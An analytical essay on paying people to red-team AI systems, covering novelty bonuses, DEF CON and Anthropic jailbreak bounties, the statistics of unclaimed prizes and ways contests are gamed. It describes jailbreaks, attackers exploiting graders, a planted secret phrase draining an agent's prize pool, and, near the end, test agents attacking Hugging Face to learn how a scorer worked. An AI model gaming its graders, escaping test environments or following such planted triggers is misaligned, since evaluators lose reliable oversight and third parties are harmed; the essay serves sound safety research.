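| | April, control | April, novelty pay | July, control | July, novelty pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

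The researchers had predicted that novelty pay would raise the combined score, but it was 22 per cent lower in April and 18 per cent lower in July. Novelty rose by only about 1 per cent, which could easily be due to chance, while harassment fell by 28 per cent in April and 22 per cent in July.

The evidence that novelty pay failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The p-values for a lower combined score are 0.025 and 0.037, but these come from one-sided tests in the direction opposite to the prediction. Two-sided tests, which allow for a difference either way, give 0.050 and 0.074. Each result is borderline by itself, but both experiments found a lower score, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. The fall in harassment is clearer, with two-sided p-values of 0.005 and 0.016.

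### Why the novelty payment failed

Lack of effort doesn't explain the result well. In April, the novelty group sent 8.5 messages per conversation and the control group sent 9.3. In July, when the novelty group could earn more than the control group, the two groups sent almost the same number, but the novelty group obtained less harassment.

Walter attributes the shortfall to the difficulty of pursuing two aims at once. Most tactics produced less harassment in the novelty group than in the control group. The novelty score also didn't correct people's choice of tactics. Both groups relied heavily on direct abuse, which worked poorly, and made less use of indirect approaches such as role play, which worked better.

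The July experiment was a weaker test of novelty pay than it might seem, because the new scale raised pay but also reduced the reward for being different. Raising a reply's novelty from 0.35 to 0.45 increased the bonus by 29 per cent in April but by only 7 per cent in July. An exact copy of an earlier reply earned nothing in April, but in July it earned as much as it would have in the control group. The July result is therefore better evidence about effort than about whether a strong reward for novelty would work.

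The score also gave people little guidance. They had to obtain a reply before they could learn that it resembled earlier ones, and the score didn't show them which areas nobody had tried.

The novelty score also did not measure the kind of variety that most sponsors want. It depended on the meaning of the model's reply, so average novelty was much the same whichever tactic people used. An attacker could score well by reusing one method to produce insults about a new subject. A new method that produced a familiar insult would score badly, even though an engineer trying to repair the model would learn more from it.

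A score based on distance from the nearest earlier reply also tends to fall as the collection grows, since almost any new text will eventually resemble an earlier one. People paid by this score earn less for equally good work if they arrive late. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in automated red teaming, where rewards for differing from past attacks lead to stagnation as the history grows.

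The novelty group scored lower than the control group late in the contest, when novelty pay should be most useful because people have already taken the obvious ideas. In the last 15 per cent of replies, the novelty group's combined score averaged 0.041 in April, compared with 0.112 for the control group. In July the scores were 0.084 and 0.106.

Paying for novelty made people's messages slightly more varied. The messages were spread 0.3 per cent more widely around the group's average embedding in April and less than 0.2 per cent in July. These differences are statistically significant but too small to matter much to a sponsor. The model's replies did not become clearly more varied.

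### An apparent saving

In the 2025 draft, Rehse and colleagues reported that novelty pay produced more novelty-weighted harassment per euro in April but not in July. In the finished version, they attribute this to the pay scale.

The April formula made the saving almost certain. The novelty group's bonuses were proportional to the combined score, so each pound of bonus bought the same amount of combined score however people behaved. The control group earned full bonuses for harassment whether or not it was new. At an average novelty of 0.37, each pound of its bonuses bought only about 37 per cent as much.

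In July, the formula favoured the control group. The novelty group earned 1.36 times the harassment bonus for a reply with a novelty of 0.36, so a pound bought about 26 per cent (0.36/1.36) of what it had bought in April, compared with about 36 per cent in the control group. Neither comparison shows that attackers became more or less productive.

The draft also gave the number of participants as "over 200", although it recorded 521 and 554 recruits. The finished version uses the combined total of 1,075.

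### Whether a minimum level of harm would help

The novelty group produced more replies that contained almost no harassment. Among replies that scored at least 0.5 for harassment, the novelty group had higher average novelty in both April (0.425 compared with 0.406) and July (0.419 compared with 0.403). Walter therefore recommends paying for novelty only above a minimum level of harm.

Paying for novelty only above a minimum level of harm is sensible, since a sponsor has no use for novel but harmless replies. But the researchers applied the minimum only when analysing the results and didn't pay anyone under such a rule. If novelty pay caused weaker attackers to fail more often, the replies that passed in the novelty group would have come from more skilled people, and the greater variety of those replies might reflect the attackers' skill instead of how they were paid. Testing the recommendation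 would require a third group, paid for novelty only above the minimum.

Skill may matter more than the bonus formula. In both groups, participants with above-median bonuses produced nearly all of the novelty-weighted harassment. Some concentration was inevitable because the bonuses depended on much the same scores, but many participants clearly struggled to get the model to produce any harassment. Professional red teamers might respond better to novelty pay, since the basic task would take less of their attention. They might also respond differently with a stronger model or another kind of harm.

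Paying for originality can increase variety when the basic task is easier. *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI* (2026) reports a preregistered randomised trial of creative writing with an AI system's help. Participants paid for originality produced a more diverse collection of texts than those paid for quality alone. The AI's help probably lets most people write something acceptable and then concentrate on making it different.

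### Paying for a general flaw

Another approach is to pay little for a single break and much more for evidence of a fault that affects many requests. Organisers tried this in August 2024 at Generative Red Team 2, a two-day event at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. Participants attacked OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, while a second model, WildGuard, filtered harmful requests and replies. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that 495 people took part and prepared 200 reports, and that the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

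Participants had to show that the system's behaviour contradicted its model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. According to a winner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one such claim was that the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups, so one bad answer wasn't enough to contradict it.

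If the claim is true, an attacker who asks 20 representative questions should expect one failure. Four or more failures would occur only about 1.6 per cent of the time, so they would be good evidence against the claim. Smaller faults take more questions to prove. An attacker would need about 150 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the true refusal rate is 90 per cent. The questions must also be a fair sample, because anybody can make a model look bad by reporting only the failures. The organisers recorded every prompt and reply, so they could check for this.

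Most participants were used to looking for single breaks, so on the first day the organisers offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. People soon began to mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each. By the end of the day, the organisers had stopped paying for single jailbreaks and required evidence of a more general failure.

The change annoyed one security engineer, but he went on to win two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in all, nearly a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the earlier $50 payments. They recommend keeping small rewards for single examples, but limiting them. That recommendation rests largely on one person's experience, though it is plausible that people need some early success before they do the slower work.

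The winner who wrote for CSET also started with a jailbreak, then noticed that the model card did not rule out legal advice and asked the model about laws that did not exist. The model described them as if they were real. The judges found the first version of the report, with eight successful prompts, promising but asked for 20. The longer version won the prize for the best single submission, and the organisers changed the model card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice.

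The sponsor paid for one finding that covered a whole use of the model, rather than paying separately for each of 20 invented laws. The repetition served as evidence for that finding.

### What the judging involved

A report on a general flaw is hard to judge. McGregor and colleagues compare the process to a small peer review, in which judges had to assess the significance of the flaw, the evidence for it and whether the flaw contradicted the documentation. The judges made quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the reports showed a single example of a known problem.

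At most 110 of the 200 reports could have earned a bounty. After the engineer's $1,000 bonus and two $500 bounties, $5,400 remained, enough for 108 payments of $50. Every further $500 award would reduce this maximum by nine.

Judging can easily cost more than the prizes. If a specialist spent an hour on each report at $50 an hour, 200 reports would cost $10,000 to review. The event also needed staff to explain the rules and help people improve their reports. A sponsor that pays for general flaws has to budget for this work.

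The judges' language skills also limited the variety of submissions. On the second day, the organisers required submissions in English because the judges had trouble assessing replies in languages such as Japanese and Korean. The rule was fair to the judges, but it discouraged people from testing a large part of what the model could do.

Even with these rules, most submissions concerned the filtering of harmful content, although the model card made claims about all common uses. While reading the reports, the organisers also found that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they intended. When WildGuard detected a problem, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the reply. Many reports reflected this one choice, directly or indirectly. The attackers could not have known this, because they could not see the details of the set-up, and a program comparing the texts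 of their prompts would probably have missed it too.

### Setting prices before people start

For a novelty payment to work, the sponsor should tell attackers where new findings are wanted before they choose what to attack. It could divide the system's uses and risks into areas and publish how many attempts and accepted findings each has had. It could then pay $500 for the first sufficiently severe finding in an area, $250 for the next different one, $125 for the third, and so on, halving each time. An attacker who expects to spend $200 worth of time on a finding would choose areas with no more than one accepted finding. The sponsor would never pay more than $1,000 per area, but later finders would still earn something.

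The starting price should be higher where a break would do more harm. Wang and colleagues found that Google received more of the most valuable bugs when it raised its top rewards. A break must meet the minimum severity before any price applies, so that nobody can earn money from a harmless reply in an untouched area.

Walter suggests that people first explore widely and then concentrate on producing harmful outputs in the promising areas. A sponsor could first pay small sums for leads, then invite the most skilled attackers to develop them. The $50 and $500 bounties at DEF CON worked somewhat like this for the engineer, although the organisers had not planned it that way.

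Judges would still have to decide whether two findings in an area are different, preferably with help from engineers who know how the system is built. The list can include only areas the sponsor has thought of, and sponsors hire outsiders partly to find others. The sponsor should therefore reserve some of the money for serious findings outside the listed areas, and pay at least as much for each as for the first finding in a listed area.

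## What does an unclaimed prize say about safety?

If a company offers $50,000 for a break and nobody claims the money, finding and reporting one probably costs more than $50,000 for everyone who knew of the offer. An unclaimed prize could then measure security in dollars, which customers would understand more easily than a list of repaired flaws.

### A reward that rises until somebody claims it

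*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. A software company can get a lower limit on this cost by paying a fixed reward for every new flaw and repairing each one until the reports stop. It can get an upper limit for a rival's product by buying a flaw in it, because a criminal could have bought the same flaw at that price. If its own lower limit is above the rival's upper limit, the company can claim its product is more secure until the rival fixes the flaw.

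A fixed reward overpays for flaws that are easy to find, so Schechter (2002) suggested in *How to Buy Better Testing* starting low and raising the reward over time. He argued that the price at which testers report a flaw then measures quality.

Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, gives the example of a company that offers $100 for a security flaw before releasing a product and raises the reward by $1 an hour. (Ozment writes "$1/day", but his totals use an hourly rate.) When somebody reports a flaw, the company pays the current reward and resets it to $100. After 14 days without a report, the reward has reached $436, and the company releases the product with a new starting reward of $250. Testers report four more flaws. Then 32 days pass without a report, and the company advertises an unclaimed reward of $1,018. The next report would reset the reward to $250, so the company can promise its customers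 only $250 at any given time.

Ozment pointed out that a growing reward is a Dutch auction in reverse. The price rises until a seller, someone who has found a flaw, accepts it, whereas in an ordinary Dutch auction it falls until a buyer does. Suppose the person who can find a flaw at the lowest cost needs $300 worth of time, and the next person needs $800. The first gains by waiting but has to report before the reward reaches $800. The reward could therefore be unclaimed at $700 even though someone had already found a flaw for $300. A fixed reward gives nobody a reason to wait, so it provides a more reliable lower limit on the cost of finding a flaw.

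The measure can also be expensive, because a company that advertises a $20,000 reward has to pay that much for every new flaw. A rival that offers no reward may have no reported flaws, and Ozment warned that customers who count repairs may think the paying company's product is less secure.

An unclaimed prize is also weaker evidence of safety when attackers can repeat an attack. Schechter suggested that a system costing $1,000 to break could protect $100 from a thief, provided the thief couldn't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A jailbreak can work thousands of times before the developer notices and blocks it. A $50,000 prize should therefore be compared with what an attacker could gain from all uses of a jailbreak, not just one.

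### The 3/N rule

The size of the prize doesn't tell us how hard anybody tried. The number of failed attempts tells us more. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If p were any higher than this, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing so many failures in a row. Statisticians therefore call 3/N the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate. Freysa's 481 failures give an upper bound of about 0.6 per cent.

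A low success rate gives little assurance of safety if attackers can easily make many attempts. At a success rate of 0.6 per cent per attempt, another 1,000 attempts would have a 99.8 per cent chance of producing at least one break.

The rule also depends on the attempts being independent, and attempts to break an AI system are not. Attackers learn from their failures, so the thousandth attempt may have a much better chance of succeeding than the first. They also copy one another. If 500 people paste in the same well-known jailbreak and it fails each time, the organiser learns little more than they did from the first failure. Once somebody finds a method that works, they can reuse it, so the success rate may jump from almost zero to nearly 100 per cent.

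Differences in skill between attackers are the biggest problem. Suppose one attacker in 200 could break a system within 20 hours and the rest never could. A contest with 183 participants would have a 40 per cent chance of including nobody who could break it. It might still record several hundred thousand failures, which would make 3/N tiny.

Counting people instead of attempts avoids this mistake. If 183 people try and all fail, 3/N gives an upper bound of 1.6 per cent on the share of similar people who could succeed with similar effort.

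### Anthropic's invited bounty

Nobody won the full $15,000 in Anthropic's invitation-only test of its Constitutional Classifiers, which required getting answers to all ten questions. Anthropic announced that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the test over two months. Its research paper gives a best estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

The unclaimed $15,000 prize would show that a universal jailbreak cost more than $15,000 to find only if attackers were confident that enough work would lead to one. Participants spent an average of 26 hours each, worth about $1,300 at $50 an hour. Someone who thinks they have a 10 per cent chance of winning $15,000 should stop once they have spent $1,500 worth of time, and many participants may have reasoned this way.

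The hours give a better bound. Dividing the 4,720 hours by three gives about 1,570, so a group like this one would probably need at least that many hours, on average, to find each universal jailbreak.

The prize was also partly claimed, because Anthropic paid for partial success. The programme cost it $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys. An answer qualified if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a model without safeguards, and nine of the 113 reports had qualifying answers to more than six questions. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report had more than five.

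Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. The partial results somewhat support him, but they probably overstate the danger because Anthropic found that the best attackers had mostly exploited the grading. They reworded dangerous questions as harmless ones, or obtained very long answers that happened to include many of the details the grader checked for.

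One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic excluded it because the attacker had benefited from a programming error, which let the model write up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged its output as harmful. Excluding it was reasonable in a test of how well the classifier detected harmful content. But a criminal could have used the same error, so the bounty did find a break in the system as a whole.

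The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product people would want to use.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a classifier-protected model for a week. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

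Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline. The company paid all four participants.

| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
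| Largest prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The two results are statistically compatible, although the first made the classifiers sound very hard to break and the second seemed to contradict it. The first test could not rule out a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours, which would produce two or three in 3,700 hours. Nor could it rule out that 1.6 per cent of participants could find one, which would mean five or six among 339 people. Given these bounds, a single success should not have been very surprising.

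The demonstration may also have been easier to beat. Anthropic had by then developed an updated version of the classifiers that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and a less strict system usually blocks fewer attacks. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, which a criminal would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real product it could have responded to suspicious users. Because so much differed, we can't tell how much of the change came from the system, the attackers or luck.

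The timing illustrates why attempts are not independent. If participants spread their more than 300,000 chats evenly over the week, about 214,000 took place before anyone finished, which gives an upper bound of one success per 71,000 chats. At that rate, the last two days should have produced about 1.2 successes, with only a 3 per cent chance of four or more. The attackers presumably learned as they worked through the questions, and the prizes may have brought in more effort. If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic could have announced that nobody had beaten it.

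### Results from 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published results for four versions of its classifiers, with top rewards for attackers between $25,000 and $35,000. It counted an attack as a high-risk break if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and as universal if the model answered all eight.

When a test produces at least one break, a larger number replaces the 3 in 3/N: 4.7 for one break, 6.3 for two, 10.5 for five and 20.7 for thirteen. The upper bounds in the table use these numbers.

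| System | Queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 100,000 queries | Upper bound per 100,000 | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0 |

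The first system used the same basic design as the prototype that had survived the invited bounty. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks in it, which by their own estimates took an average of 27 hours each. The new version was much less strict, so the comparison isn't exact, but the earlier result did not carry over to later versions of the design.

Anthropic describes the production system as the most robust of the four. It had the lowest rate of breaks, but that rate is based on a single break. If it were no harder to break than the first system, and the two systems' 14 breaks fell at random among the queries, it would still have about a 15 per cent chance of having one break or none. The improvement is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the rates.

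The queries were also far from independent. Attackers sent the production system about 114 an hour, or roughly one every 30 seconds, so many must have been small variations on the one before.

The third system shows most clearly what the 3/N rule can miss. With no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, the upper bound is one in 190,000, the lowest of the four. But this bound applies only to the people in the bounty, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experts outside it did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

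Finding the one high-risk break of the production system took one participant 30 hours, worth $1,500 at $50 an hour. All the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, worth about $87,000. Schechter's cost to break, which concerns the most efficient attacker, probably lies between these figures, because the first leaves out everyone who tried and failed and the second includes people who might never have succeeded.

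### What to publish with an unclaimed prize

A sponsor that wants people to treat an unclaimed prize as evidence should publish at least six things.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Some may not be attacks. In 2026 Anthropic left out users whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked, because they might have joined for other reasons. |
| Hours | People remember their hours imperfectly. Anthropic combined its logs with estimates from 69 participants and published the margin of error. |
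| Participants' skill | Failure by beginners says little about experts. Anthropic invited 405 people, mostly from about 800 applicants whom a Claude model had graded on skill, effort and ethics. |
| Access | Attackers do better when they know how a system works. Anthropic described the design to participants in the invited bounty and told them which answers had passed. |
| Exact success criteria | Requiring ten answers instead of six, or excluding programming errors, can turn a break into a failure. |
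| Better-paid uses for a break | Somebody may have found one and sold it, or kept it for another contest. |

The count of participants needs a definition too. In the invited bounty, Anthropic counted people as active if they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. For the public demonstration, Anthropic gives a total of 339 participants, but its chart shows the same number passing the first question, so the total may leave out everyone who failed that question.

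Sponsors have the hardest time learning about breaks that earn more elsewhere, because the people who sell them won't tell the sponsor. Redmond Magazine's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007) reports that the security company iDefense paid one researcher hundreds of dollars for each of about a dozen flaws. Another researcher, Charlie Miller, tried to sell two flaws, including one to the government for $50,000. If the maker of that software had offered $500 and heard nothing, the unclaimed reward would have been no evidence that the flaw was hard to find.

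Miller decided such sales weren't worth the trouble. He struggled to find buyers, and in one case the software's maker fixed the flaw before he could complete the sale. An unclaimed prize can therefore still be informative when other buyers offer a high price. The sponsor can at least publish what other buyers openly offer for similar attacks and say whether another company was running a contest at the same time.

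### What a failed attack does tell us

Some security experts doubt that these tests are worth much. In *Bug Bounties Are Not Security*, Schneier calls bounties a reasonable addition to a security programme but no substitute for hiring analysts and testers. He quotes a comparison with a company that scraps its delivery trucks, throws its packages into the street and rewards anyone who delivers one. A bounty doesn't ensure that anyone looks for flaws or that those who do look in the right place.

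Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, made a broader objection in 2007 when he described security tests as a "badness-o-meter". The security newsletter tl;dr sec explains that the meter's readings run from "your security sucks" to "we don't know". If a tester fails to break in, the customer learns only that this tester couldn't do it within the time and scope allowed.

McGraw is right that no number of failed attacks can prove a system secure. But if we know who the testers were, how long they had and what they could attack, we can infer that similar attackers would probably fail under the same conditions. After Anthropic's invited bounty, a criminal group with the same mix of skills and the same access as the participants should have expected to spend at least 1,570 hours on a universal jailbreak of the prototype, or about $79,000 worth of time at $50 an hour. That expense would deter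 many people, though not a government.

Anthropic also reports that none of the successful attacks in the test used well-known universal jailbreaks, which still worked on models without classifiers. An unskilled attacker who copied one from the internet would probably have failed.

These limits apply only to the version tested and to the tools attackers had at the time. A prize that nobody claimed for 90 days may be weak evidence about the next 90 if the developer has since changed the model or attackers have better software.

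Comparisons are more reliable than absolute numbers, and Ozment thought an unclaimed reward was mainly useful for comparing systems. A sponsor could ask the same people to attack an old system and a new one, with the same questions and prizes. If they broke the old system ten times in 500 hours and never broke the new one in 5,000, the new one would be roughly 30 times as hard for them to break, even at the upper bound of its estimated break rate. Outside experts might still break both, but the sponsor would have good evidence that the new system was an improvement.

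## How can these schemes be cheated, and whom can they harm?

An attacker wins the prize when the judge accepts a break, so they can win it by fooling the judge instead of breaking the system. Defenders and organisers can also take money they haven't earned, and even an honest contest can harm people who never entered it.

### Fooling the judge

When Anthropic opened its public demonstration in February 2025, a bug in the interface let people advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. If Anthropic had already been offering its prizes, the bug might have cost it $10,000.

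As a system gets harder to break, attackers have more reason to try to fool the automated judge instead. Suppose one in 1,000 attempts breaks the system, and the judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of failed attempts. For every 1,000 attempts, it would accept one real break and about ten false ones. A person can check those 11 or so with little effort before the sponsor pays.

That check doesn't help an attacker whose real break the judge rejected. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* contest scored submissions automatically but let people appeal to human judges, who reviewed the appeals after the contest closed. By then somebody else may have claimed a prize for the first break, so if an appeal succeeds, the organiser should use the time of the original submission to decide who was first.

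Attackers can also write the harmful text themselves and get the model to repeat it. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* rules for the spring 2025 contest required the model itself to produce most of the harmful content.

With agents, the organiser can check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Dziemian and colleagues used two automated judges in 32 of their 41 scenarios. One was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The other scored the agent's final reply against written criteria, such as whether the reply concealed the attack from the user. Attackers would find it hard to cheat the first judge, because it only compared the agent's actions with a list. But they had some influence over the reply that the second judge scored. Two scenarios relied on the second judge alone, and these were probably the easiest to cheat.

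In the 2018 proposal by Brown and colleagues, a break would count only if all the human judges, at least three for each picture, were certain what it showed. Suppose three judges each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accepting an ambiguous picture. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept it only once in 1,000 times. But a team that uploads ten such pictures a day for 90 days has a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The real chance could be higher, because a picture that misleads one judge may well mislead the others.

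This is why defenders could appeal to a review board, which would explain publicly whenever it overruled the judges. The organisers also planned to release every picture with each judge's answer.

Requiring all three judges to agree also means rejecting more genuine breaks. If each judge recognises a valid picture 90 per cent of the time, all three will do so only 73 per cent of the time. The board would therefore re-examine every rejected picture before awarding the defender's prize.

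### Extra accounts and shared attacks

Prizes for newcomers are especially easy to claim more than once. An experienced attacker could have used one known attack on ten new accounts to collect ten of the $100 newcomer prizes in the spring 2025 contest. Gray Swan bans extra accounts, and an organiser can enforce such a ban fairly cheaply by checking identities only when it pays out a prize. But a cheat can use a friend's name, and the check may put off honest people who prefer to stay anonymous.

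Sharing an attack can be more profitable than opening extra accounts. Suppose a $15,000 purse is split equally among 3,000 breaks, and one attacker earns $250 for 50 of them. If nine friends submit the same 50 breaks, all ten together earn about $2,170, but the sponsor learns nothing new from the duplicates.

Gray Swan told participants in its 2025 contests not to discuss jailbreaks until it had awarded all of a challenge's prizes, but it can't see their private messages. Comparing submissions can reveal shared attacks, but looking only for exact matches misses altered copies. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates from their results by comparing a digital fingerprint of each attack, and changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. The ban also prevents honest people from working together. An organiser could let them register as a team and compete for one prize.

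### Saving a break for the next contest

Attackers can profit from withholding a break even when the prize isn't growing. Suppose another break would add $5 to an attacker's share of the current purse, while the next contest will pay $100 for the first break of a new model. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15 to 50 per cent of successful attacks on agents also work on different models. At those rates, the withheld break would be worth $15 to $50 on average in the next contest, if nobody else used it first.

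Dziemian and colleagues hope to update their results every quarter through further contests, which would give attackers regular chances to save their attacks for the next one. A sponsor could reduce the incentive by paying similar rates between contests, but it would still have no way to know what attackers were holding back.

### Defenders who attack themselves

A defender that knows how to break its own agent can claim the prize through a second account. It only gets its own money back if it put up the whole prize, but if attackers' fees have enlarged the pool, it takes those too.

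InjectMe's tournament mode shows how much this could be worth. Suppose the stake is $1,000 and each attempt costs $10, of which $8 goes to the pool and $1 to the defender. The contest ends after 500 attempts, and each attempt by an outsider has a 0.3 per cent chance of success. An honest defender would gain about $370 on average.

Suppose the defender has a working attack. Each failure brings in $9, but each attempt carries a 0.3 per cent risk of losing the whole pool. Once the pool reaches about $3,000, after 250 failures, the risk outweighs the gain. The defender raises its expected gain to about $590 by taking the pool at that point if nobody else has. The other players lose their chance at a pool that their fees helped to fill.

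The platform could send the fees to the next round instead, so that a defender who attacked its own agent would recover only the stake. But the prize would then not grow during the contest, and that growth is much of what attracts players.

Brown and colleagues' rules partly avoid the problem. A team that staked its own money on a defence and then broke it would only win that money back. But when the organisers put up the money, a team that no longer expects its defence to last 90 days could ask a friend to break it and share the prize. The review board can withhold prizes from cheats, but only if it finds out about the arrangement.

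If an agent guards a secret that the organiser chose, the defender may attack their own agent to learn the secret and pass it to an accomplice. Giving each attacker a different secret would make a stolen one useless to anyone else.

### What organisers know and control

An organiser may know an agent's hidden instructions and which attacks nearly worked in testing. Gray Swan bars its employees, contractors and anyone involved in internal testing from winning prizes. Brown and colleagues propose letting researchers associated with the contest take part but not win. Review board members would also stay out of decisions about recent co-authors, advisers and others with whom they had a conflict of interest.

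These rules can't stop an employee from passing inside information to a friend. Publishing the model's instructions, as Freysa's developers did, removes the most valuable thing to leak, but staff may still know more than the players about how the model tends to respond.

An organiser can also change the system during a contest. If a developer repairs a weakness between the attack and the judging, the attack may no longer work when the judge tries it. The organiser should record which version each person attacked and judge the attack against that version. Freezing the system for the whole contest would be simpler, but a company can't responsibly leave a serious weakness in a product for a month to keep a contest fair.

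Some contest terms leave attackers with little protection if the organiser refuses to pay. The terms of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* let GSMA, a trade body for mobile operators, replace judges and change the judging criteria at any time without notice. GSMA's decisions are final, and it won't discuss them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Payments are on a sliding scale, at the company's "sole criteria and discretion".

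Without such terms, a contest with thousands of submissions could produce too many disputes to settle. But attackers should allow for the risk that the company will reject a valid report. If they put that risk at 20 per cent, the expected value of a $35,000 prize falls to $28,000.

Outside judges make an unfair refusal less likely. The British institute both sponsored and judged the spring 2025 contest. That April, Gray Swan (2025) announced the addition of the institute's American counterpart as a second judge, which gave the judging some independence.

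### What sealed hardware and automatic payment prove

Contests built on cryptocurrency are meant to replace trust in the organiser with technical proof, mainly through published code, automatic payment and sealed hardware (a trusted execution environment).

Sealed hardware is a protected part of a computer chip that runs a program while preventing the computer's owner from reading or altering it. When the program loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the organiser has published the code, players can compute its fingerprint themselves and check that it matches the signed one.

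| Safeguard | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published code and instructions | What the rules of the program are | Whether the organiser is running that program |
| Sealed hardware | That a particular program is running and its operator isn't altering it | Whether the program is fair, and what its authors know about its weaknesses |
| Automatic payment | That the prize money exists and will go to whoever the program names | Whether the program names the right person |

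The hardware's proof covers only the code that runs inside it. If the program sends each message to a language model on another company's servers, that company could still change the model. Players also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have found several ways to extract secrets from such chips. Some require physical access to the computer, which the organiser may have.

Defenders could also steal the prize pool if an agent's instructions are hidden. A defender could write a secret phrase into the instructions, tell the agent to release the money to anyone who uses it, and then claim the pool from an anonymous account at any time. Sealed hardware would not prevent this, because it would keep the phrase hidden and carry out the instructions as written. Nobody outside could tell the theft from a clever attack.

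The organiser could publish the instructions when the contest ends and use the hardware's measurement to prove they are genuine. This would expose a planted phrase, but perhaps only after the prize had been paid. Delaying payment until people had read the instructions would help, though someone would then have to decide whether to cancel the payment.

Automatic payment also makes mistakes in the rules harder to correct. A review board could have refused to pay the player who won Freysa's Meme Engine by triggering the judge's test mode, but it could also have refused to pay an honest winner. For a large prize, it is probably safer to delay payment briefly and let an independent person stop it than to rely on an irreversible program or give the organiser complete discretion.

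### AI agents as contestants

An AI agent can easily make thousands of attempts, so it can find weaknesses in the judging as well as in the system being attacked. Many contests have responded by restricting automation. DEF CON 33's rules banned scripts and bots. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* let people use AI tools to write attacks but required them to submit each attempt by hand.

Bans on automation are hard to enforce, because a program can send messages at the pace of a person typing. They also make a contest less realistic, since criminals can automate their attacks. Gray Swan's *Machine in the Middle* contest allowed automation and set out to compare the speed, success rates and techniques of people working with AI agents with those of people working alone.

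Agents can also leave the test and attack something else. In August, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's test agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the automated scorer worked than to steal the answers.

Kahn reports that Gray Swan's October 2026 rules require a person to operate each AI agent being tested. Anyone caught ignoring an agent that does things it shouldn't is barred from that contest and future ones. The same principle makes sense for agents that contestants use as attackers, because it gives contestants a reason to watch their agents and limits how many one person can sensibly run.

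However, the penalty is small compared with the possible damage. Someone who expects to win $500 a year loses little by being excluded, while a company attacked by a stray agent could lose millions. A deposit large enough to cover that would keep almost everyone out, so the organiser has to do most of the prevention itself. Gray Swan has its own staff and outside testers try to escape from its simulated environments, and it monitors agents for signs that they have broken out.

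### Prizes that teach people to attack

In a report on AI safety bounties written in the first half of 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities considered the risk that a bounty could teach people skills they later use for crime. A bounty could also lead people to produce dangerous instructions or test a dangerous ability on real targets. For example, someone trying to show that a model can run a phishing scam might send the e-mails to real people.

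Alex Rice, then HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Rethink Priorities that people very rarely learn ethical hacking and then turn to crime. He also argued that well-resourced criminals will probably find a dangerous weakness anyway, so a bounty mainly increases the chance that someone well-intentioned finds it first. HackerOne sells bounty programmes, but his second argument is reasonable when the developer can fix the weakness quickly. It is weaker for AI models, because a flaw may remain for months after many people learn about it.

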